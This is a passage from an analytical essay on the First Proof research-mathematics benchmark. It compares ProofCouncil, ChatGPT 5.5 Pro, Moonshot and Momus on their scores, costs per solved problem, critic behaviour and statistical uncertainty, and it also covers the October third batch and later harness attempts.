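There is a reasonable defence for giving OpenAI's entry a second chance but not ProofCouncil, although it looks unfair. OpenAI's entry was only a model and a prompt, so repeating a failed query didn't change the entry. ProofCouncil was a complete program with its own error handling, and the rules required each program to attempt all ten problems without further interaction. That error handling should arguably have covered an unreliable API, and a longer timeout might have been enough.

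I don't find this defence fully convincing as a reason to prefer the official comparison, though.

ProofCouncil and ChatGPT each seem to have had a fault unrelated to mathematics, and a mathematician using either system would have tried again. The official score of six to five includes a retry for ChatGPT but not for ProofCouncil, so it slightly understates ProofCouncil's lead. The score would have been six to four with no retries, and probably seven to five if both systems had been given one.

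The editors made no allowance for Momus's technical faults either. They could make an educated guess about ProofCouncil because two other systems had used the same base model on the same problem, but they had no such comparison for Momus.

### Six or seven in other accounts

Most other published accounts that give a score for ProofCouncil report six. Castelvecchi reported six out of ten in *Nature* two days after the results came out, with no range. Moskowitz, writing for Harvard, called ProofCouncil the most successful system but didn't give its score.

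Schmitt and colleagues also claim six for their own system, although they had the most to gain from a seven and could have quoted the editors' remark to support it. They treat Problem 6 as uninformative and leave it out of their detailed analysis, which is why they give ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a four, the lowest figure in Howlett's range.

The main exception comes from the organisers. In October, First Proof announced that ProofCouncil, like OpenAI's model, had answered two more problems correctly than in the previous batch, reaching nine. That implies a June score of seven rather than six.

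Perhaps First Proof had decided to credit ProofCouncil with Problem 6. The "six or seven" could also be a mistake. Someone may have applied "two more" to both systems when it was true only of OpenAI's model, or confused ProofCouncil's score with the combined total of seven. A change in the grading standard is less likely, because the June passing grade already set aside citation and exposition, as the October release does when it counts correct answers.

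The press release only implies the June score, so it is weak evidence against the written verdicts. Depending on which June score is right, ProofCouncil seems to have improved by two problems or by three. Neither figure measures progress well, because the problems were different and, as *From Solvers to Research* points out, so was the scoring.

Scientific American gave AI a "C–" in its headline, which fits a score of seven better than six. On a common American grading scale, 70% is just enough for a C– and 60% is a D–. But the headline may refer to the combined total, or the editor may have chosen the grade for how it sounded.

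Six out of ten is the right figure for ProofCouncil's result in the test. The rules asked for ten answers and it returned nine, and a benchmark that gave points for unseen answers would have no clear limit on what to credit. But the technical failure on Problem 6 matters when estimating what the system could do, because a score of six with one technical failure is better evidence of ability than a score of six with four failed proofs.

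### The other seven

Some of the confusion arises because seven is also the number of problems that at least one system solved. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading this total as a 70% score for any one system.

The combined score also depends on the work of the thirty referees, because someone running all four systems would still have had to pick out the correct answers. On Problem 1, Momus's answer contradicted the other three. On Problem 5, ProofCouncil and ChatGPT both claimed a complete proof, but only ProofCouncil's worked.

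## Did the harnesses improve on their base models, and at what cost?

ProofCouncil solved two problems that its base model, GPT-5.5 Pro, failed to solve alone, but it cost about 30 times as much per problem. Moonshot used the same model and cost even more, but solved no additional problems. Momus solved Problem 7, which its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had failed to solve in the 30-minute screening tests. But the graded run didn't include Gemini on its own, so it is hard to tell how much the harness helped.

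On the nine problems where both had an answer graded, ProofCouncil solved six and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four. The margin is small, since it comes from only two problems, 3 and 5. If the systems were equally good and their results differed on two problems, ProofCouncil would solve both of them, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro neither, a quarter of the time by chance.

The answers are better evidence. ProofCouncil proved something new on both problems, while ChatGPT relied on theorems that didn't apply or weren't in its sources. ChatGPT might have done better on a second try, since a model's answers vary from run to run, but First Proof gave it only one attempt at each of these problems. In the later runs by Jiang and colleagues, the Plain configuration also missed both.

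Moonshot solved the same five problems as ChatGPT but had far fewer incorrect citations, so the harness may have improved the references without improving the mathematics.

Zhao and colleagues, who built the Georgia Tech harness RMA, had their own panel of mathematicians grade the June systems. The panel passed seven of ProofCouncil's answers, three each of Moonshot's and ChatGPT's, and one of Momus's. These totals differ from the official ones, but ProofCouncil again scored higher than its base model, ChatGPT, and Moonshot again scored the same as ChatGPT.

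### Costs, tokens and running times

| System | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | Cost | Running time | Solved | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 289.21 | 18.94 | $3,186 | 22.9 hours | 6 | $531 |
| Moonshot | 39.47 | 20.08 | $4,799 | 23.1 hours | 5 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.47 | $117 | 5.8 hours | 5 | $23 |
| Momus | 36.94 | 78.35 | $1,014 (estimated) | 7.8 hours | 1 | $1,014 |

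Output tokens include the model's reasoning and its answer. ProofCouncil's figures leave out Problem 6, for which it has no log.

The running times aren't directly comparable. Each harness worked on its problems in parallel, so its figure is the time from start to finish. ChatGPT's 5.8 hours is the total time for nine separate queries, excluding the retry on Problem 6. If First Proof had sent those queries all at once, they would have finished when the slowest one did, so the harnesses were slower than ChatGPT by more than the difference in the table.

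The first three costs are what the AI companies charged. Momus's logs recorded only tokens, so Abouzaid and colleagues estimated its cost from Google's list prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 Pro at $30 and $180, 15 times as much. Momus was therefore the cheapest harness even though it generated about four times as many output tokens as either of the others. At GPT-5.5 Pro's prices, its run would have cost about $15,200.

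Those prices account almost exactly for the ChatGPT and Moonshot bills. ProofCouncil's tokens would have cost about $12,100 at the same rates, nearly four times its actual bill. Most of its input was *cached*, meaning that the provider had already processed the same text in an earlier call and charged much less to reuse it. ProofCouncil also used cheaper models for some of its work, such as GPT-5.5 in its compute agent.

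The next table breaks down the cost in dollars by problem, with solved problems in bold.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **49** | **189** | **13** | 142 |
| 2 | **86** | **562** | **12** | 85 |
| 3 | **712** | 637 | 16 | 80 |
| 4 | 951 | 208 | 10 | 79 |
| 5 | **313** | 642 | 11 | 61 |
| 6 | No log | **218** | **11** | 72 |
| 7 | **44** | **480** | **13** | **115** |
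| 8 | 321 | 757 | 14 | 198 |
| 9 | **36** | **516** | **8** | 81 |
| 10 | 673 | 589 | 8 | 100 |

ProofCouncil was fairly cheap on problems its base model could already solve, probably because it can stop early. It cost $215 on Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, compared with $46 for ChatGPT and $1,747 for Moonshot.

It spent $1,945, or 61% of its total, on Problems 4, 8 and 10, all of which it failed. Problem 4 alone cost $951, more than any other answer in the batch. Abouzaid was presumably referring to that answer when he told Scientific American that the systems sometimes ran up almost $1,000 in charges and still got the wrong answer.

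### Was the extra computation worth it?

In a post, Sanjeev Arora, one of Momus's developers, called it a "sobering take-away" that OpenAI's plain prompt solved research mathematics 10 to 40 times more cheaply than the academic teams' custom prompts. His range roughly matches the total costs. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT, Moonshot 41 times and Momus 9 times. Per solved problem, the ratios are about 23, 41 and 43 respectively.

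ProofCouncil's average of $531 per solution understates the cost of its additional solutions, because it includes four problems that ChatGPT also solved for about $12 each. On the nine problems that both systems answered, ProofCouncil cost about $3,080 more than ChatGPT and solved two more problems, so each additional solution cost about $1,540.

But ChatGPT's low price is only useful on problems it can solve. Its $11 attempt at Problem 5 had a fatal error that a non-expert would struggle to find. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $313 and produced a correct proof by a new route, on a problem that had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. A researcher stuck on that problem would probably be happy to pay $313 for the proof.

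ProofCouncil spent three times as much on Problem 4 as on Problem 5 and got only a partial answer. Nobody knows beforehand which way a problem will turn out, so a mathematician has to pay for both kinds of attempt.

Abouzaid worries that grant proposals will include large budgets for buying tokens from technology companies. He called this "an economic question" about research funding and productivity. A group that ran ProofCouncil on 100 problems a year at its June cost of about $350 each would spend about $35,000, which some departments could afford but many could not. Costs had fallen by the third batch in October, but people may make more attempts when each one is cheaper.

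The bills also leave out some of the work. Schmitt and colleagues had to design their system, and they report that their practice runs cost about $213 per problem, or roughly $7,000 for all 33. Somebody also still has to check the answers, and an hour of a specialist's time spent on a wrong proof could easily cost more than the $11 spent generating it with ChatGPT.

One compromise is to try the plain prompt first and use a harness only if it fails. This would have kept the cost low on most of the problems that ChatGPT solved. But it only works if failures are recognised, and ChatGPT presented its wrong answer to Problem 5 as a complete proof. ProofCouncil already works somewhat like this. Its first draft is a single call to GPT-5.5 Pro, and a critic then decides whether to continue, so the value of this approach depends heavily on the critic.

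### How well did ProofCouncil's critics work?

Schmitt and colleagues concluded from the logs that, on almost all the problems, the critic helped prevent incorrect solutions from being accepted. They describe three cases in which its judgement was especially important or went wrong.

On Problem 10, fresh critics rejected all seven drafts that the critic with memory had accepted. The referees later asked for major revisions, so the fresh critics were right. Without them, ProofCouncil would have stopped early with an incomplete proof. The extra rounds still didn't produce a passing answer.

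On Problem 8, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected because it depended on an unproved claim. To find out why, the team gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro in three stages:

1. With only ProofCouncil's answer, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions.
2. After it saw the human solution, it changed its verdict to major revisions and recognised that a substantial part of the proof was missing.
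3. After it saw the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that ProofCouncil hadn't proved the central claim and that the cited papers didn't support it.

So GPT-5.5 Pro could find roughly the right place in the proof but badly underestimated the problem there, which is the weakness in graders that Dang and colleagues had described. It made this mistake when it didn't have the human solution, and a critic also has to judge the size of a gap without one.

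On Problem 3, the critic rejected every version of an answer that the referees passed. The rejections are easy to defend, because the answer was partial and the critic had no information that the human solution was also partial, but Schmitt and colleagues count them as a failure. They didn't lower the score, but they probably added to the $712 bill.

The practice problems also provide some evidence that criticism improved the proofs. When GPT-5.5 Pro audited the logs, it estimated the progress after each round and marked some problems as solved only after several rounds of feedback. Schmitt and colleagues warn against relying too much on these estimates. Their caution is sensible because GPT-5.5 Pro was the main author of the proofs and also judged their progress.

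### What did the council and the compute agent add?

The council's most useful and most expensive member was a separate instance of GPT-5.5 Pro, which contributed ideas on Problems 3, 5 and 10. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested a correct direction on Problem 3 and made useful comments on Problem 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost much less and was less decisive, but it supported the chosen approach on Problem 5 and suggested relevant analogies on Problem 3.

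The council therefore helped on both problems where ProofCouncil's results differed from its base model's. It is a little surprising that the best adviser was the same model as the author. Different companies' models may have different strengths, but much of the benefit may have come from asking GPT-5.5 Pro a narrow question in a new conversation.

ProofCouncil used the compute agent most on Problems 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10. The agent searched the literature and tested claims from the drafts, and in several cases it found a counterexample or showed that a proposed step failed. Schmitt and colleagues thought it was most useful when the author had a definite claim to check, and less useful when the author needed a new strategy. This fits Problem 4, where ProofCouncil had plenty of computation available but never found Guth's main idea.

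All this comes from reading the logs of one run. The team didn't run ProofCouncil again without the council or the compute agent, so nobody knows whether it would still have solved Problems 3 and 5. It might have found the same ideas after a few more rounds. Schmitt and colleagues didn't try to minimise the cost, and they suggest that better stopping rules and cheaper models for simple tasks could give similar results for less money.

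### More computation or better design?

A harness might succeed only because it spends more. ProofCouncil's $3,186 would have paid for 27 runs of OpenAI's plain prompt on all ten problems. Some of those extra attempts might have succeeded, although someone would have had to pick out the correct proofs. First Proof didn't run this comparison, so the June results can't separate the effect of ProofCouncil's design from the effect of its budget.

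Moonshot's results suggest that generating more tokens isn't enough by itself to improve on a base model. Moonshot generated slightly more output tokens than ProofCouncil, mostly or entirely from the same model, but solved no more problems than a single query did.

Zhao and colleagues tested the question more directly on the same ten problems by giving a generic loop of criticism and revision the same $1,850 budget as their own harness, RMA. Their panel passed four of the loop's answers and eight of RMA's. When they raised RMA's spending to $3,571, the panel still passed eight. This suggests that design mattered a lot and that extra spending eventually stopped helping. They ran these tests after the human solutions had become public, although a person screened every web page to keep the solutions out.

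SOOHAK Challenge Hard, a set of 40 unpublished problems at or near research level, allows a cleaner comparison of RMA with its base model. The benchmark's organisers ran and graded each system three times. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 12.5% of the problems alone and 42.5% inside RMA. GPT-5.5 solved 35% without a harness, so switching from Claude Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5 would have given three quarters of the improvement that RMA gave. The organisers didn't equalise computation, and RMA presumably used much more than either model alone.

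Other teams have found ways to use an expensive model less often. *Danus* (2026) describes a harness that runs its workers and its checker on GPT-5.5 and uses GPT-5.5 Pro only occasionally, because calling it continuously would cost too much. The harness tests the stronger model's suggestions, so they can be useful even if most are wrong. ProofCouncil, by contrast, used GPT-5.5 Pro for every draft and every review.

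Harnesses also helped later models in at least some cases. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a successor to GPT-5.5, failed to find a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry even with expert guidance. Inside a harness called Pharos, the same model found one in 20 hours without help. Liu's examples show that a model can succeed with a harness where it failed without one, but not how often this happens, because Liu chose the examples and helped build several of these systems.

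Liu also argues that stronger models make the simpler parts of a harness unnecessary, such as detailed instructions written for a weak model. Pharos dropped several features of Danus for this reason. Liu expects the parts that control the input to each model call, or that separate one role from another, to remain useful for longer. ProofCouncil's fresh critic is one of these parts. A better model might write a better proof of Problem 10, but after seven drafts it could still be biased toward its own argument.

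## How much do the scores say about AI's ability in mathematics?

No humans were tested on the June batch. Most people who heard about the results probably saw one of two headlines that make it sound like an exam people and machines took together. *Scientific American* gave AI a "C–", and Castelvecchi's article in *Nature* said that humans outperform AI.

### Did humans outperform AI?

The humans were bound to get ten out of ten, because a problem could enter the batch only if its author already had a proof. The scores therefore can't reflect a success like the AI proof of the general tree-lattice theorem, which Greene and McCoy had been unable to prove.

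A score of ten for the humans is slightly generous, because Milojević and Sudakov only partially answered Problem 3. A referee who insisted on complete answers would have given the humans nine.

That score was also the combined work of seventeen named contributors, each working in their own specialty, who spent between a few hours and five months on a problem. An expert then checked each proof, and some authors revised theirs before the test. The AI systems had 24 hours for all ten problems and no outside feedback. Probably no mathematician could have solved six of these problems in a day, since few people know enough about both von Neumann algebras and tropical geometry to understand all the questions.

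Castelvecchi's article claims only that the systems fell short of *top* human expertise, which is narrower than its headline. Problems 4, 8 and 10 are good evidence for this, because specialists had solved them in at most eight pages and no system could solve them. Guth needed about two weeks of part-time work for Problem 4. So a specialist with a few weeks to spare could still solve some problems that these systems couldn't.

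That doesn't show how often the specialist would win. To find out, someone would have to give the same problems to mathematicians in the right fields who hadn't seen or solved them, and record how many they finished in a day, a week or a month. First Proof has no such group, and the nearest substitute is the authors' rough estimates of difficulty.

AI systems and mathematicians may also be good at different things. Abouzaid told Scientific American that in one case an AI used a strategy that the problem's authors had considered but found too tedious to pursue. An AI system can solve some problems by doing work that people find too tedious, without having an idea they lacked.

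### What is 60% a percentage of?

A score of six or seven out of ten has to be judged by how the organisers chose the ten problems. Research has no syllabus, so the score can't be read like a C– in a course, which suggests that the student has learned about 70% of the material.

Some of the organizers' choices made the test harder for AI. They asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight, which left out the routine lemmas that take up much of a mathematician's time. They also screened the candidates against public models and dropped two that were close to published results. If ProofCouncil had also been given those two and solved both, it would have scored eight out of twelve, or 67%.

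Other choices made the test easier. Every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, whereas an open problem may need a hundred pages or have no proof at all. Four of the problems (2, 4, 6 and 10) also stated exactly what to prove. A mathematician who has just thought of a statement doesn't know whether it is true, and may waste months trying to prove something false.

The success rate is much lower on problems that nobody has solved. In the practice runs that Schmitt and colleagues describe, researchers judged five of ProofCouncil's 21 reviewed answers (24%) to be complete solutions, although the system was still changing at the time.

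OpenAI has since tried a newer model on a much larger collection of problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 major open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. OpenAI described 63% of those results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems posed. That rate is a tenth of ProofCouncil's June score, but it is a far greater achievement because the problems were much harder.

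The 60% success rate applies to short, finished, fairly surprising results that public models had failed to get in half an hour, not to research mathematics in general. Mathematicians might see a higher rate on ordinary lemmas, and would probably see a much lower one on the central questions of their research.

The test also gives the systems questions that someone has already chosen. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, and they say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it.

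The June scores also give at best a lower bound on what AI could do at the time, because the strongest unreleased systems were not tested.

### How much of the result was luck?

Ten problems are a very small sample. A system that solves 26% of problems like these in the long run would still get six or more out of ten about one time in forty, and a system that solves 88% would get six or fewer about as often. The exact 95% confidence interval for a score of six is therefore roughly 26% to 88%. The interval is 19% to 81% for a score of five and 0.3% to 45% for Momus's score of one.

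Small differences in score are weak evidence that one system is better than another. If two systems each had a 55% chance of solving any given problem, and their results were independent, they would finish with different scores more than four times out of five.

Comparing two systems problem by problem is more informative, because both face the same questions. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro differed only on Problems 3 and 5. ProofCouncil solved both, which could easily be luck. To reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance, it would have had to solve every problem that ChatGPT solved and six more. Even its lead over Momus falls just short of that level, because it solved every problem that Momus solved and only five more. If two equally good systems differed on five problems, one of them would win all five one time in sixteen.

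The mathematics in the answers is a better reason than a significance test to think that ProofCouncil was stronger than Momus. Momus tried to prove false statements and invented a definition, and the test does not take either into account.

Disagreement between referees added much less uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues list every referee's recommendation, and for 38 of the 39 submissions all the recommendations fell on the same side of the pass mark. The exception was Moonshot's badly written answer to Problem 7, where two referees asked for minor revisions and the third asked for major revisions. If the editors had followed the third referee, Moonshot would have scored four.

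Referees who share a room and can ask each other questions may agree more than referees who work separately. The panel that the Georgia Tech team assembled later passed three of ChatGPT's answers, while First Proof passed five, so a different set of experts might have changed a score by a problem or two.

The confidence intervals are also calculated as if the ten problems were a random sample from a larger collection. But First Proof picked them to balance fields, places and difficulty, and nobody can say exactly which collection they represent. The uncertainty about AI's ability in "research mathematics" is therefore greater than the intervals reflect.

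### What the June test did well

Even so, the second batch was a better test than the first. In February nobody could be sure how much help the systems had received or which of their proofs were correct. First Proof fixed both weaknesses in June by running the code itself and having experts grade the answers blind. Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon, told Castelvecchi that the organisers had planned the second batch more carefully, though he isn't a complete outsider, because the institute he runs agreed to host the online forum for First Proof's summer problems.

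The published failures may be the most useful part. First Proof fixed the list of problems in advance and released every answer, so anyone can read the 22 that didn't pass, along with the logs and the referees' objections. Companies usually disclose much less when they announce results. Leech and colleagues report that only ten of OpenAI's October results came with the prompts that produced them. They also count three proofs that OpenAI had already withdrawn and 14 that had needed repairs, though they note that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

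A larger benchmark would narrow the confidence intervals, but it would have to give up something, such as checking proofs. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* mentions Benchmarks in Leipzig, a set of 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. A score of 60 out of 100 has an interval of about 50% to 70%. The questions all have a unique, well-defined answer, which makes them easy to mark, but a correct answer doesn't require a correct proof. Three of the four June systems correctly answered yes to Problem 8, but none of the four proved it, so a test that checked only the answer would have recorded three successes.

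Proofs need expert readers, and First Proof used thirty referees for two days to grade four systems on ten problems. At that rate, a hundred problems would need three hundred referees. Running each system several times on the same problems would require fewer new specialists and would at least show how much its answers vary, but someone would still have to read every answer.

### The third batch

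First Proof repeated the test with new problems in October 2026, which is the best check on the June results. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. The systems ran between 2 and 5 October, again with 24 hours each and no human input. Thirty experts met at Carnegie Mellon on 8 and 9 October to grade the anonymised answers.

The referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Jiang and colleagues explain that the correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5. Wrong answers could lose points, which was a reason to submit nothing when a proof was doubtful. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems blank.

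First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems. The table adds the number of correct answers and the exact 95% interval for each score.

| System | Base models | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and three others | 9 | 55% to over 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No harness | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 12% to 74% |
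| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 0% to 31% |

ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra $36, compared with about $3,200 for ProofCouncil and $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. ProofCouncil therefore went from 27 times the price of the plain OpenAI model to 52 times. But it solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, at an extra cost of about $930 each. In June its official score was only one higher than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's, for about $3,070 more.

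ProofCouncil solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra solved. Adding the two June problems gives ProofCouncil five wins and one loss over the two batches. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time, so most of the evidence that the harness helps still comes from the proofs themselves. The October comparison also isolates the harness's effect less well than the June one, because ProofCouncil could call GPT-6 Astra Pro, which OpenAI didn't enter on its own.

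MerLean, a harness with access to GPT-6 Astra, solved four problems, three fewer than GPT-6 Astra solved with a single prompt. A harness can apparently make a good model perform worse, or at least fail to use its full ability.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an *open-weight* model, one whose internals are public so anyone can download and run it. Its answers cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them had major errors. The reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would put it at least ten months behind. First Proof contrasts this with the lag of about four months that the research group Epoch AI measured on general benchmarks in May. But nobody ran the underlying model, Kimi K3, without the harness, so Humanize's design may explain some of the failure, and one system is weak evidence about open-weight models as a group.

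A count of correct answers also leaves out the quality of the citations and exposition, which have separate scores. ProofCouncil got nine problems right, but only seven of its ten answers had adequate citations, and a third of its answers got a negative average score for exposition. GPT-6 Astra cited the literature adequately in four of its ten answers. In June, the referees found a citation problem in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers and six of ProofCouncil's nine, so the citations seem to have improved, although the two panels may not have applied the same standard.

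### Did AI improve between June and October?

AI's ability in mathematics almost certainly improved, but the scores can't show by how much. ProofCouncil rose from six successes to nine, and OpenAI's model from five to seven. If nothing had changed and ProofCouncil's 15 successes had fallen at random among the 20 problems, October would still have come out ahead by at least three about 15% of the time.

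The problems were also different. Longer human proofs suggest that the October set was harder, but proof length is a poor guide to difficulty, as the authors' working time was in June. The scoring also changed, so a system that gave no answer when unsure could have avoided a penalty in October but would have gained nothing by doing so in June.

The costs are easier to compare, since each is the price of one attempt at ten research problems. It is also easier to compare systems within the same batch. In both batches, ProofCouncil scored highest, and OpenAI's plain model achieved most of that score for a small fraction of the money.

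First Proof could have improved the comparison simply by entering GPT-5.5 Pro again in October with its old prompt. If it had solved five of the new problems, the two sets would have looked about equally hard, and GPT-6 Astra's seven would have been easier to interpret. Testing one old system on ten problems would have given only a rough calibration, but it would have cost around $100 and taken some of the referees' time.

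### Later attempts on the June problems

Testing new systems on the old problems keeps the questions the same, but the solutions have been public since 10 June, so the systems could have seen them. The Georgia Tech harness RMA later solved eight of the ten problems, according to its developers' panel of mathematicians.

Ansatz, a harness that Jiang and colleagues ran with GPT-5.6 Sol from 13 to 17 September, had the highest total. Ten copies of the model worked in parallel and saved what they had proved to a shared memory, so that later sessions could continue from there. The copies had no web access, so they couldn't look up the solutions, but this doesn't rule out that the model had seen them in training.

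On the first run, with a limit of under seven hours per problem, Ansatz's own AI verifier accepted its solutions to eight problems as complete. The team then removed the time limit for Problems 3 and 4. On Problem 4, an operator also made the system consult another model call about its strategy, after which it produced a ninth solution. The solution to Problem 3 was still partial after the system had used 322 million tokens and accepted 4,102 intermediate statements, but the team counts it as a tenth pass.

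Eight is therefore the fairest number to compare with ProofCouncil's six, though it comes from a newer model and no outside expert has graded the proofs.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Ansatz's verifier doesn't approve everything. It accepted solutions to nine of the ten October problems, the same nine for which human referees passed ProofCouncil's solutions. It never accepted a solution to the remaining problem, although Ansatz used more tokens on it than on any other and GPT-6 Astra solved it with a single query.

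By the end of 2026, AI systems were solving many well-known open problems, a task well beyond anything First Proof tested in June. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release alone covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one AI-ranked list, and that 42% of the release's results came with a complete proof checked in Lean.
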